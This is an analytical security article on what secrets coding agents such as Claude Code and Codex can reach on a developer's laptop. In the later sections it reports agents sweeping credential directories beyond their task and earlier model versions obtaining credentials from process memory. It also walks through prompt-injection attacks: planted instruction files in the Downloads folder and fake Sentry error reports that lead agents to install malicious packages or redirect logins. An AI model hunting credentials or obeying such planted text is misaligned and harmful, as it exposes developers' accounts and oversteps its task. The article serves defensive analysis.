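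The network evidence for the Gmail connection is weak, however. grith cites a connection to a Google Cloud address, but Google rents such addresses to other companies. The article also attributes two of the session's three outbound connections to plugin updates. The third presumably went to Anthropic's model, so none would be left for Gmail.

grith probably misread Codex's network calls. It reports that both of Codex's connections to OpenAI used port 65535 instead of 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and warns that a firewall allowing only port 443 would break Codex. But OpenAI's standard Linux builds of Codex use a C library called musl, which makes connect calls with port 65535 while it looks up a host name. musl uses these calls to rank the addresses it has found, and they send nothing over the network.

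The real connections may be missing because the company excluded system calls that returned a negative value, treating them as failures. Many programs start a connection without waiting for it to complete, which makes connect return a negative value even if the connection succeeds a moment later. The same filter could have removed some of Claude Code's connections, so the count of three isn't reliable either. The filter can't have hidden successful file opens, which return a positive number. Given this and the shell explanation, the company's file counts seem more reliable than its accounts of why things happened.

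### A later trace of startup

For *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, grith later measured what the two agents do before any real work begins. It asked newer versions of both, Claude Code 2.1.250 and Codex 0.149.1, to reply with the single word "ok". It ran each agent five times from a cold start on the same machine and recorded the sessions with its own product instead of strace.

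| Median per session | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process starts | 4 | 111 |
| Host name lookups | 12 | 26 |
| Attempts to set up io_uring | 0 | 9 |
| Directories created | 3 | 1 |
| Files deleted | 2 | 0 |

Most of the processes Codex started were `lsb_release`, a command that prints the name and version of the Linux distribution. Codex ran it between 88 and 112 times per session. grith couldn't find the reason, calls it waste rather than theft, and asks readers for an explanation. Codex also started seven login shells per session, while Claude Code started none. In March, Claude Code seemed to have the wider reach, but in these traces Codex was much busier. Neither comparison is much help in judging which agent is safer to run.

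The io_uring row qualifies Codex's zero in March, which covers only ordinary system calls. io_uring is a Linux feature that lets a program place file and network operations in a queue shared with the kernel, where they don't appear as separate system calls. If the March version of Codex opened any files this way, the strace log would have missed them. There is no sign that Codex read environments through io_uring.

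grith also describes a mistake that it caught before publication. Its first analysis selected events by time, and so attributed network lookups from another session on the machine to the agent under test. The corrected version selects them by session. The March trace didn't have this problem, because strace followed only the agent and the processes it started. The company says openly that the startup figures come from one machine and one person's configuration, and that they will vary elsewhere.

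The published table has no row for environment files, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code 2.1.250 still scans them. The company may well have the data, since the product's log covers file operations. grith also doesn't name the four processes that Claude Code started, one of which could have been `ps`.

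## What the browser, editor, chat client and keyring expose

In its March test, grith recorded Claude Code opening the environment files of Firefox, VS Code, Slack and the keyring, but did not log their contents. On most desktops, those files would contain few secrets. Browsers and chat clients keep their logins in other files and in memory, and the keyring keeps passwords in an encrypted store. The protections for these locations differ considerably between Linux, macOS and Windows. On Linux, few of them stop a program that runs as the same user while the developer is logged in.

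### What a desktop program's environment contains

When the developer starts the browser from the desktop's menu, the browser gets its environment from the login session. Most of the entries are ordinary settings. To someone who wants to get into the developer's accounts, an entry is a secret, a service address or nothing useful:

| Variable | Typical value | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HOME, PATH, LANG | Directories and a language | Nothing useful |
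| DISPLAY or WAYLAND_DISPLAY | Where to reach the program that draws the screen | Service address |
| DBUS_SESSION_BUS_ADDRESS | Where to reach the session bus, which carries requests between desktop programs | Service address |
| SSH_AUTH_SOCK | The path of ssh-agent's socket | Service address |
| API_TOKEN | A long random string | Secret |
| HTTPS_PROXY | The address of a company's web proxy, sometimes with a user name and password in it | Nothing useful, or a secret |

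A filter that removes variables with sensitive words in their names, such as TOKEN or KEY, would miss passwords in proxy and database addresses. Some proxies require a login, and developers usually supply it by writing the password into the address. Database addresses often contain passwords for the same reason.

Secrets such as API_TOKEN normally get into a desktop program from the shell that launched it, which can happen without the developer noticing. For example, if a command-line tool opens a login page while no browser is running, the browser may start as a descendant of that tool and inherit its environment, including any tokens the shell had exported. If a browser is already running, the new process normally passes it the web address and exits, so the running browser doesn't receive the tokens.

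On many Linux distributions, the desktop session also reads one of the user's profile files at login. A developer who exports a token in that file gives a copy to nearly every program in the session. On a machine as busy as grith's, well over a hundred `environ` files could contain the same token.

### Where browsers keep login cookies

The browser received the cloud console's cookie from the console's website after the browser had started, so the cookie is not in the browser's environment. The browser saved it to a database in the developer's home directory to keep the developer logged in after a restart. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* explains that someone who replays a stolen session token skips both the password and the second factor.

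Chrome encrypts the cookies in its database, so their safety depends on who can get the key. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) describes a different way of protecting the key on each operating system.

On Linux, Chrome keeps its encryption key in the desktop's keyring, either KWallet or GNOME's. An agent that copies only the cookie database gets encrypted values, but any program run by the same user can generally get the key from an unlocked keyring. Some developers run a minimal desktop without a keyring. On those desktops Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, stores saved passwords as plain text, according to Chromium's *Linux Password Storage*, which doesn't cover cookies. Firefox has long kept its cookies in an unencrypted database protected only by ordinary file permissions, which allow the agent to read it.

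On a Mac, Chrome's key is in the Keychain, Apple's version of a keyring. The Keychain keeps a list of trusted programs for each item, and macOS normally prompts the user before giving the item to any other program. An agent that requested Chrome's key would therefore trigger a prompt that the developer could refuse.

The Windows Data Protection API encrypts data with keys tied to the user's account. Google says this protects cookies from other users of the machine and from some attacks by someone who physically has the computer, but not from malicious programs that run as the logged-in user. The old Unix threat model doesn't cover such programs either.

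### App-Bound Encryption and its limits

In July 2024, Google added App-Bound Encryption to Chrome 127 on Windows, starting with cookies. When Chrome encrypts data, a service running with system privileges records Chrome's identity inside the encrypted result. When a program later requests decryption, the service checks that program's identity against the record and rejects the request if they differ. Another program can still copy the database and call the Data Protection API as the same user, but this no longer decrypts the cookies.

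Google acknowledged when it launched App-Bound Encryption that malware could get around the check by gaining system privileges or by injecting code into Chrome. Windows often lets one program inject code into another run by the same user without any special privilege. Downing writes in *Behind a Fake Claude Code Installer* that the encryption makes attacks harder but does not defend against code running as the user. Google justifies it mostly as a way to make attacks easier to detect, because legitimate software should not inject code into a browser and antivirus programs can treat injection as a sign of an attack. Chrome also writes an event to the Windows application log when a check fails.

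Downing works for the security company Ontinue, which reported in May 2026 that it had found malware that recovered the App-Bound key. The malware was an infostealer, a program that collects stored logins and sends them to its operator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026), the victims had searched for how to install Claude Code, clicked a sponsored result and run a command from a fake installation page. The infostealer took cookies, saved passwords and payment data from Chrome and several related browsers.

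Ontinue's evidence comes from one campaign, but the weakness was already known. In November 2024, four months after Google introduced the protection, researchers at Gen Digital, another security company, described a different infostealer that used the same general method. Downing dates the new sample to March 2026, about two months after Chrome changed the relevant interface, and the sample already supported the new version.

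If an agent merely comes across Chrome's cookie database while searching the home directory, any of these forms of encryption will keep the agent and the model provider from getting a usable cookie, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. The differences matter when a program tries to get the key. That is easy on Linux with an unlocked keyring, normally causes a prompt on a Mac, and requires the program to behave like malware on Windows.

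### Cookies that only work on one computer

In April 2024, three months before App-Bound Encryption, Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials, a defense that doesn't depend on stopping anyone from copying cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) points out that sophisticated malware can read both the files and the memory where a browser keeps login cookies, and concludes that no software-only protection is reliable on any operating system.

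Device Bound Session Credentials, a defense in Chrome, limits how long a copied cookie works on another computer. At login, Chrome creates a pair of keys in the computer's security chip, and the private key can't leave the chip. The website then issues only short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove that it still has the private key each time it needs a new one. Someone who copies a cookie to another computer can't supply that proof, so they can't renew the cookie when it expires. Google reports a significant reduction in session theft where it has tried this, but gives no figure.

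Few sessions have this protection so far. Each website has to add support for it. It arrived on Windows in Chrome 145, according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, or in Chrome 146, according to his later post with Ackerman and Ehinger. It has been on by default there for Google's own accounts since May 2026, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Macs began to get it with Chrome 147, but when Helme tried to test it on his Mac for *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, he found that Google had put his browser in a control group without it. He also found that Chromium's source code turns the feature on by default only for Windows, so the example laptop, which runs Linux, probably doesn't have it.

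Even with this protection, a program on the developer's own computer could act through the signed-in browser, because the private key would be on that computer and Chrome would keep renewing the cookie.

### When the agent gets the browser by design

Some agents can use the signed-in browser as a tool. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general desktop work, does its file and command-line work in a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Pluto Security analyzed the macOS version in March 2026 and found that the virtual machine blocks programs from opening network connections directly, sends permitted traffic through a proxy, and checks the destination against a list of allowed hosts.

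If the user installs an optional extension, Cowork controls the user's real copy of Chrome on the Mac, with its existing cookies and logins. Anthropic discloses this. The extension puts the agent's tabs in a separate group, but Pluto Security notes that the separation is only visual, because those tabs share a profile and cookies with the user's own.

The agent can use the extension to open pages, read their text, fill in forms, take screenshots and run JavaScript in a page. It can also use the developer's login without having a copy of the login cookie. If it opens the cloud console, Chrome sends the cookie with the request, and the console treats the agent's clicks as the developer's. The agent may be unable to read the cookie itself, because many websites mark login cookies so that JavaScript can't read them.

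Cookie encryption and device binding don't help here, because the requests come from the real browser on the right computer. Pluto Security advises users to close sensitive tabs before they let the agent control the computer. That hides the tabs' contents, but the user stays logged in, so the agent could open the same site again. Logging out of the console, or giving the agent a browser profile with no console login, would prevent it from using the session.

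### The editor's tokens and login helpers

On the example laptop, the editor is the only desktop program with a plaintext secret in its environment, the API token it inherited from the first shell. Editors also add their own variables to the environments of the terminals they open.

To push code over HTTPS, git needs a user name and a password or token, which VS Code can supply. The editor sets one environment variable in its terminals that names a helper program for git to run when it needs a login, and another that gives the path of a socket where the helper can reach the editor. If the developer has connected a GitHub account to VS Code, the push can go through without a prompt.

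These variables contain service addresses, so reading them doesn't reveal the GitHub token. But the editor gives git a token through these services, so another program that could use them might obtain a copy. An agent started in the editor's terminal inherits the variables, and its git commands work with the developer's GitHub login straight away. The agent on the example laptop runs in a separate terminal and doesn't inherit them, but it can read them in the `environ` files of programs the developer starts from the editor's terminal.

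VS Code's synchronization feature keeps its login in the operating system's credential store, according to VS Code's *Settings Sync*. Extensions have logins too, and their developers can use protected storage but don't have to. On Linux, where the security company Aikido's extension stores its login depends on the encryption mode, according to Aikido's troubleshooting page *VS Code*. Encrypted mode normally puts the login in the system keyring, while unencrypted mode puts it in a database of editor settings in the home directory.

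An agent might well open that database for an innocent reason, such as a developer's request to find out why an extension keeps forgetting its settings. If the extension had stored its key there unencrypted, the key could enter the model's context. To get a secret from the keyring, the agent would have to request it deliberately.

### The coding agents' own logins

Coding agents also keep logins on the laptop, where a second agent, or a command that the first one runs, may be able to read them. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* reports that Claude Code stores a short-lived access token and a long-lived refresh token after the developer signs in. The refresh token can obtain new access tokens until someone revokes it. The same store contains the login tokens for any MCP servers the developer has connected, so reading it can give access to a company's source code or internal documents.

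On Linux and Windows, Claude Code keeps all this in a plain-text file that only the user's account can normally read. On a Mac it uses the Keychain, where Silverfort found that any program running as the user could get the tokens without macOS showing a prompt. The Keychain should be safer than a plain-text file, but Claude Code creates its Keychain item without tying it to Claude Code. Silverfort confirmed this on version 2.1.185 and thinks other versions are very likely affected.

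macOS does support a stricter arrangement, and Anthropic already uses it in the Claude Desktop app. The app encrypts its tokens and keeps only the encryption key in the Keychain, where macOS ties the key to the app's signature. When Silverfort had another program request that key, macOS demanded the user's password. Anthropic closed the report on the ground that it trusts processes of the same user, but later said it was tracking a stricter setting for Claude Code as additional hardening.

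Silverfort, which sells identity security products, argues that the Mac version's use of the Keychain is in one respect worse than a plain file. Security software can raise an alarm when an unexpected program opens a file, but few products watch for this kind of Keychain access. The argument is fair for a company that monitors its laptops, but on a developer's unmonitored laptop, a program running as the same user can get the tokens either way. A file alarm also has to exempt Claude Code itself, which constantly opened its own credentials in vmitro's trace. The alarm could still catch a separate command that Claude Code ran to open the file.

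Some companies route Claude Code through their own gateway, which keeps the model provider's API key off the laptop. Silverfort set one up and found that a refresh credential for the gateway was still stored in the same Keychain item. The credential worked until the company disabled the user's account, but only from machines that could reach the company's private network.

Criminals have started to steal these logins. Symantec, a security company, reported on 15 October that new versions of an infostealer called Aoki take files belonging to AI coding assistants (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Earlier versions targeted browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. The newest one takes a Claude Code settings file, cookies from the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps, and Codex's configuration and .env files. It also takes credentials for Amazon's cloud and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor,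 Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro.

A file on Aoki's list doesn't necessarily contain a login. The Claude Code file that Symantec names, .claude.json, identifies the account, but Silverfort says the tokens are stored elsewhere. Agents' configuration files can contain other secrets, though. Gen Digital notes that the settings for MCP servers may include API keys, but adds that a stolen configuration doesn't give access to every connected service, because some use short-lived credentials or protected storage, or require a new login.

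Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes another infostealer, which the security company SOCRadar analyzed in August. It has a module for eight developer tools, including VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. For several of these tools, it targets the local database of sessions and workspaces.

Many developers also log in to their AI provider's website, and the browser stores that login as an ordinary cookie. Okta searched a collection of data, released on Telegram on 2 August 2026, that infostealers had taken from 5,871 computers. The collection contained 561 different Anthropic session tokens from 404 machines, but only 164 of the tokens were unexpired. It also contained 32 Cursor tokens from 26 machines, and half of those tokens were unexpired. Some of the unexpired tokens may no longer have worked, since a provider or employer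 can revoke a session early. Okta also found 24 still-valid API keys for AI services.

### The chat client

Slack's desktop client, like VS Code, Claude Desktop and many other desktop programs, uses Electron, a framework that packages a web application with its own copy of Chromium. A chat client built this way is in effect a browser that visits one site. It has its own profile directory, and its login is typically a cookie, a token in the site's local storage (a small database that a web page can write to), or both.

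An Electron chat client may protect its cookies and tokens less well than Chrome protects its cookies. Electron's cookie encryption is off by default, so the client's developer has to turn it on. Chromium generally doesn't encrypt local storage, so only file permissions protect a token stored there unless the client adds its own encryption.

Electron's *safeStorage* describes a feature that client makers can use to encrypt stored data. On a Mac, the feature keeps the encryption key in the Keychain, where other programs can't get it unless the user approves. On Windows, it uses the Data Protection API, which protects the data from other users but not from other programs run by the same user. The feature doesn't include Chrome's App-Bound Encryption.

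On Linux the result depends on whether Electron finds a keyring. If it finds none, it encrypts with a password written into its own source code, and its documentation calls data encrypted this way unprotected. Anyone can look up that password, even though the file would look encrypted to an administrator who opened it. Client makers can check for this at runtime and refuse to store the secret, or at least warn the user.

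The client's environment, by contrast, rarely contains the session. The developer logs in through the client's window after startup, when the `environ` file no longer changes. On later starts, the client loads the saved login from its profile directory. Its helper processes, such as the one that draws the window, can get what they need directly from the main process. The six Slack environments in the March trace therefore probably contained the usual desktop settings and service addresses, and possibly something exported by a shell.

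Another program may still have a token for the same workspace in its environment. Teams often write small scripts that post build results to a chat channel, and these usually get their token from an environment variable. If the developer runs such a script on the laptop, its `environ` file reveals more than the chat client's.

### Keyrings, key agents and their addresses

grith drew particular attention to the keyring's environment. The file contained the address of the session bus, which grith describes as information an attacker would need to query the keyring, while noting that it doesn't reveal any stored passwords. But an agent that starts in a desktop terminal normally has the same address in its own environment. On most current distributions the address is also easy to predict, because it is a standard path with the user's ID in it. Opening the keyring's file probably gave Claude Code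 nothing that it didn't already have.

A program requests a secret from the keyring by sending a message over the session bus with identifying details, such as a server and a user name. These details are not secret, and the keyring may store them unencrypted. If the keyring is unlocked, it returns the secret. On the example laptop, the mail program gets its password this way every morning.

According to GNOME's FAQ, any program with the user's privileges can read the secrets in any unlocked keyring, including that mail password. The FAQ is old, but the basic design seems to have lasted. NVD's *CVE-2018-19358 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes the same behavior and marks it as disputed. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-19358* doesn't count it as a vulnerability, since desktop Linux can't fully separate one user's programs without something like a sandbox or container.

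The encryption still protects against some attacks. GNOME distinguishes passive attacks, such as stealing the laptop or copying its disk, from active ones, in which the attacker has some access to the user's running session. A thief who takes the example laptop while it is switched off gets the encrypted keyring but not its password. An agent that the developer starts after logging in has some access to the running session, so it falls into the active category.

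ssh-agent works differently, because it doesn't give out the keys it holds. When the developer connects to a server, the SSH program sends ssh-agent some data from that connection, and ssh-agent returns a signature made with the private key. The server checks the signature against the public key it has on file. The private key stays in ssh-agent's memory throughout, and since ssh-agent is non-dumpable, the coding agent can't read it there.

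The coding agent can still use the key through ssh-agent. If it inherits the socket's path and runs git over SSH, ssh-agent signs the request just as it would for the developer, which most developers want. The same access would let a misdirected coding agent log in to any server that accepts the key. Developers can set ssh-agent to require confirmation before each signature, or to drop a key after a set time, but it does neither by default.

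The consequences depend on whether a program copied a secret or only used it. A copied mail password works from any computer until the developer changes it. Access through ssh-agent lasts only while the program can run on the laptop and reach the socket, and the key is loaded. If the coding agent only used a key, replacing the key may be unnecessary, but someone has to check what the agent did on the servers, since it could have added a new key there that keeps working.

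The protection covers only the copy in ssh-agent's memory. Most SSH keys also exist as files in the developer's home directory, and ordinary file permissions let the coding agent open them. Unless the developer set a passphrase, the file is unencrypted and the coding agent can copy a usable key without going through ssh-agent.

Apple's Keychain can restrict access to a stored password to particular programs, as it does for Claude Desktop. The Windows credential store generally gives saved passwords to any program run by the same user, much like GNOME's keyring.

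### Process memory

Every secret in this section is unencrypted in a program's memory at some point, because the program couldn't use it otherwise. Encrypting the secret on disk doesn't protect that copy. On the example laptop, Yama stops the agent from accessing the memory of the browser, the editor and the chat client. Some Linux distributions turn this restriction off to make debugging easier, and the agent could then read the memory of any dumpable program run by the same user. Even with Yama on, an agent that opens a browser to test a web page can inspect that browser's memory. This is harmless if the browser uses an empty test profile, but much less so if it uses the developer's own.

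### The display server

The display server draws windows on the screen and passes keystrokes to the right program. Under X11, the older of the two systems in common use on Linux, any connected program can normally watch what the user types into other windows, capture their contents and send them fake keystrokes. GNOME classes this kind of eavesdropping as an active attack. A program could record a password as the developer types it, even if the browser protects the resulting cookie. Wayland, the newer system, sends keystrokes only to the window that has the focus, and programs usually need to go through a permission prompt to record the screen. Older programs that run under Wayland through a compatibility layer can still watch one another. The display's address in the environment looks much the same under both systems, but it is more useful to a hostile program under X11.

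### What the agent can reach on the example laptop

This table applies when the keyring is unlocked, ptrace_scope is 1, and the agent runs without a sandbox. It shows what the operating system would let the agent do, whether or not an agent would try.

| Program | Item | Kind | What the agent could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | Home directory, language and similar settings | Nothing useful | Read them, to no effect |
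| Browser | Display and session-bus addresses in its environment | Service address | Read them, though it normally has its own copies |
| Browser | The cloud console's cookie | Secret | Copy it from Firefox's database, or from Chrome's with a key from the keyring |
| Editor | The API token in its environment | Secret | Copy it |
| Editor | The path of the Git login socket, in its terminals' environments | Service address | Possibly obtain the Git login |
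| Editor | Extension logins | Secret | Copy them from a settings database or through the keyring |
| Chat client | Display and session-bus addresses in its environment | Service address | Read them, though it normally has its own copies |
| Chat client | The workspace session | Secret | Copy it from the client's profile, in some cases with a key from the keyring |
| Keyring | The session-bus address in its environment | Service address | Request stored secrets, which it could do with its own copy of the address |
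| Keyring | The mail password | Secret | Copy it while the keyring is unlocked |
| ssh-agent | The socket's path, in many programs' environments | Service address | Have ssh-agent sign with the developer's keys |
| ssh-agent | A private SSH key | Secret | Use it but not copy it from memory; copy the key file if it has no passphrase |
| Claude Code, if installed | Its login and MCP tokens | Secret | Copy them from a plain-text file |

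## How access to secrets turns into loss

The loss of a secret within the agent's reach can begin in four ways. The harness may collect the secret during normal operation. The model may look for a secret the task doesn't need. Someone may plant instructions that the model follows. Or the agent may install or run malicious code that takes the secret directly.

| Cause | What opens the secret | Does it enter the model's context? | How it could reach an outsider |
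| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine collection | The harness, or a command that needs the secret | Usually not | Someone publishes or steals a copy, such as a session transcript |
| Overreach by the model | A command that the model chose | Often, through the command's output | The model puts it somewhere public |
| Injected instructions | A command or settings change that an attacker suggested | Sometimes | The instructions supply a destination |
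| Malicious code | The code itself | No | The code sends it to its operator |

### Routine collection by the harness

A harness has to read some secrets to work. Claude Code needs its own login for every request to the model, and git may need a token to push. Other reads have no obvious purpose, such as the scan of 256 environment files in grith's March test. A secret is most likely to then reach the model's context through command output. For example, a developer might ask the agent to fix a failing test whose error message includes the database address with the password in it. Running the test is part of the job, and nobody is looking for the password. But the harness sends the error message to the provider and saves it in the session transcript, and the developer may not notice.

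The password still hasn't reached anyone hostile. It could if, for example, the developer attached the transcript to a public bug report or an infostealer copied it from the home directory. The second is a realistic worry because infostealers already collect coding agents' files. An agent's routine collection of secrets matters mostly because it leaves extra copies for someone else to find.

### A model that reaches beyond its task

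A harness opens mostly the same files every time it starts, but the files a model opens depend on its approach to the task, and it may search far more widely than the developer expected.

grith's *Wait* describes what may be an example. The company had Codex work on a bug in how grith's own product handles DNS, the system that turns host names into network addresses. The job consisted of reading source code in one repository and doing a few web searches. Codex ran with its own approvals and sandbox turned off. The remaining barrier was grith's supervisor, which pauses each system call, gives it a risk score, and then allows it, refuses it or asks a person.

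During this work, code inside Codex spent about four and a half minutes going through the home directory and /usr/lib. grith logged 2,090 file and directory operations in 707 directories. The code tried to open locations used by SSH, the encryption program GnuPG and Amazon's command-line tool, as well as the secrets directory of an unrelated personal project. The supervisor held 11 of these attempts for a person to decide on, and grith says Codex never read what it was trying to open. Half an hour later, a similar sweep went through system directories.

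Under the heading "The smoking gun", grith points out that each of the 707 directories had a word such as "secret", "token" or "credential" in its path. However, the product logs only operations that trip its filters, and such words do. A search of every directory on the disk would have produced the same log, because the product would not have logged the ordinary directories. grith acknowledges this possibility but argues that the effect on the disk was the same.

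Other details fit a broad search better than a hunt for credentials. Of the 2,090 operations, 2,063 were harmless matches on the word "token", in places such as build files for a cryptocurrency library. Another 11 were the held attempts, and grith doesn't explain the remaining 16. Some of the blocked paths, including GnuPG's, are directories, and opening a directory gives a program only a list of file names. The later sweep went through kernel headers, which aren't used to store passwords, and triggered an alert on a DNS security key that is public by design. A program looking for credentials could have gone straight to a few well-known files. Still, this is an inference from a filtered log, and a clumsy hunt for credentials might look much the same.

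grith did establish that the sweep came from Codex or something running under it. The supervisor only follows programs that it started, and the process list contained nothing unexpected. No separate search tool was responsible, so grith attributes the reads to the engine in which Codex runs code that the model has written.

The cause is unclear. The model may have written a file search that started at the top of the disk instead of in the repository, or it may have followed an instruction in a page or file it had read. A compromised dependency is also possible, since Codex was fetching the latest version of a browser-control tool from npm. grith found no evidence of an injection or a bad dependency. The post doesn't include the code that performed the sweep or the model's messages, which would probably show the cause.

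The supervisor stopped the 11 held attempts before the software could open anything. Without the supervisor, the code's output would have determined what reached the model. A search that prints the names of matching files would have sent OpenAI a list of paths, while one that prints matching lines could have sent it keys.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview provides better evidence that models look for credentials. It reports that earlier internal versions of the model sometimes searched for credentials nobody had given them and in several cases obtained them, including by inspecting process memory.

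An agent that finds a credential this way may use it, even if it never passes it on. Suppose the agent on the example laptop lacks permission to restart a test server, finds the editor's API token and tries that instead. If the token also covers the production servers, the agent could restart one of those by mistake. Revoking the token afterwards wouldn't undo the restart, which would appear in the service's log as the developer's action.

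An agent can also publish material its user didn't mean to make public, with no attacker involved. According to Anthropic, an earlier version of the same model was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public GitHub page, which the employee had not intended. Anthropic doesn't say that the material contained a secret, but a model with a token in its context could expose the token the same way.

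### Instructions planted in the Downloads folder

An agent that oversteps its task and reads a secret usually has no particular place to send it. Someone who injects instructions can give the agent both a reason to open the file containing the secret and a place to send it.

In October 2026, the company Forever Security described a planted instruction file that it had found on a customer's computer. Developers use such files to explain how a project works, and coding agents read them when they start in a folder (AGENTS.md for Codex, CLAUDE.md for Claude Code). According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the planted file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

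Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever notes that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Operating systems make the user approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they have no such check for text files, which were harmless until programs began following instructions in them.

Forever then tested the file on Codex. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package, whatever the user had asked for. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command.

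In that test, the model's role ended when Codex ran the package. Ordinary malware would carry out any theft after that, and the stolen secrets wouldn't need to enter the model's context.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so Forever wrote a different file for it. The file contained instructions for a small settings change that sends Claude Code's requests to a server the attacker controls, which the file described as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change about 50% of the time.

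The login token then reaches the attacker without passing through the model's context, because Claude Code attaches it to every request as usual and those requests now go to the attacker. Someone who searched the transcript afterwards could find the settings change but probably not the token. The researchers replayed a captured token to Anthropic's service and got into the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code on the machine during the same session.

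The 90% and 50% figures come from different attacks, so they don't show that Claude Code is about twice as safe as Codex. The press reports don't give the number of attempts for either. The result also depends on the folder, since Codex follows the file only in a trusted folder. Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

Forever says that about half of its customers have run agents in the Downloads folder, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code starts there among them. But the coverage describes only one planted file outside Forever's own tests, so there is little evidence yet about how often attackers use this method.

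Coding agents are meant to read the instruction file in their folder, but a harness doesn't have to let the model change where the harness sends the user's login. Claude Code already asks a person to approve such a change in normal use, so its makers evidently don't regard it as an ordinary edit. Forever's researchers therefore seem too generous when they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the file is working as designed.

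### Instructions planted in an error report

The attacks on the Downloads folder work only if someone starts an agent there. Tenet Security, which sells security for autonomous agents, tested text that arrives through a tool the developer deliberately connected.

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains how an attacker could use this key to submit a false report. When the developer asks the agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker's text looks like Sentry's advice for fixing the error, and the agent runs the command recommended there.

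Tenet claims an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says it confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. In another example of the confused deputy problem, agents ran the command even when their prompts included an instruction to ignore untrusted data.

The article doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 85% or break it down by agent. The figure counts attempts in which the agent ran Tenet's code, which is a step before the loss of any particular secret.

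Tenet also counted 2,388 organizations with public keys that would accept a false report. Probably far fewer would lose anything, because the attack also needs a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to deal with errors. The agent must then be able to run the harmful command without anyone noticing it.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists environment variables among the secrets the attack makes accessible. The agent's own variables are the easiest to take because the attacker's program would normally inherit them. On the example laptop, these don't include the API token. To get it, the program would also have to read the editor's `environ` file.

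### How far the injection results generalize

Forever and Tenet both sell protection against the attacks they describe, but academic researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight coding agents by intercepting their messages and, where they could, reading or reverse-engineering their code. In all eight, an outsider's text could reach the model by at least one route. Seven loaded a project's instruction files without telling the user.

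The researchers then looked for weaknesses in how each agent approved actions, handled files and ran commands, and combined those weaknesses into complete attacks. They could run commands of their choice in five agents and steal data from outside the project directory in four. Neither attack required the user to do or approve anything. The researchers withheld the products' names while the vendors dealt with the flaws, and the agents have since had more than a year of updates, so a company can't use these counts to decide which agent to avoid today.

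More recent tests have had similar results. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reports that AI Now Institute researchers got Claude Code and Codex to run a planted program while the agents were reviewing third-party code in modes that let them approve their own commands. Backslash Security planted an instruction file that made Codex read cloud keys or npm tokens and store them for later collection while it ran an unrelated command. Codex did not ask for approval in the mode the company tested, which is meant for unattended use. A patch has since blocked that version of the attack.

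Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The attack success rates from 2026 may therefore overstate how often injection will work on 2027 models.

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts, for example by sending false error reports to thousands of projects. If an attack works once in 100 tries and the tries are independent, 100 tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most of the proposed defenses rely on the model's judgment, which is what injection targets.

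### Malicious code needs no help from the model

When an agent installs a package, the package manager may run a script that came with it, and the project may load the package's code later. Both run under the developer's user ID unless a sandbox or separate account prevents it, so they normally have the same access as the agent.

The model requests an installation and gets back a message that it succeeded. The package can open files without the model's permission, so even a model that refuses every suspicious instruction offers no protection at this point.

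The model influences which packages end up on the laptop. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes the researcher Alon Hertz, who says that agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either. Jha and colleagues report that models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who noticed a name that models often invent could publish a malicious package under it.

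The npm package codexui-android let people use Codex remotely through a web page, and it worked as advertised. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports that it was harmless for about its first month. Then an update on npm added code that stole Codex logins. That code never appeared in the source on GitHub, so a developer or coding agent could have reviewed everything there and found nothing wrong.

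For about a month, each time someone ran the package, it read the file where Codex keeps its login and sent the contents to the attacker's server, according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*. The stolen data included a refresh token, which Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who discovered the theft, says doesn't expire. The attacker could therefore keep using the victim's account without the password, even after the victim deleted the package.

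The login never had to enter a model's context. The reports don't say that agents installed the package, and many users presumably installed it themselves because they wanted the web page, but the package would have had the same access either way. The 29,000 weekly downloads aren't a count of victims, since automated systems also download packages and one person may download a package many times.

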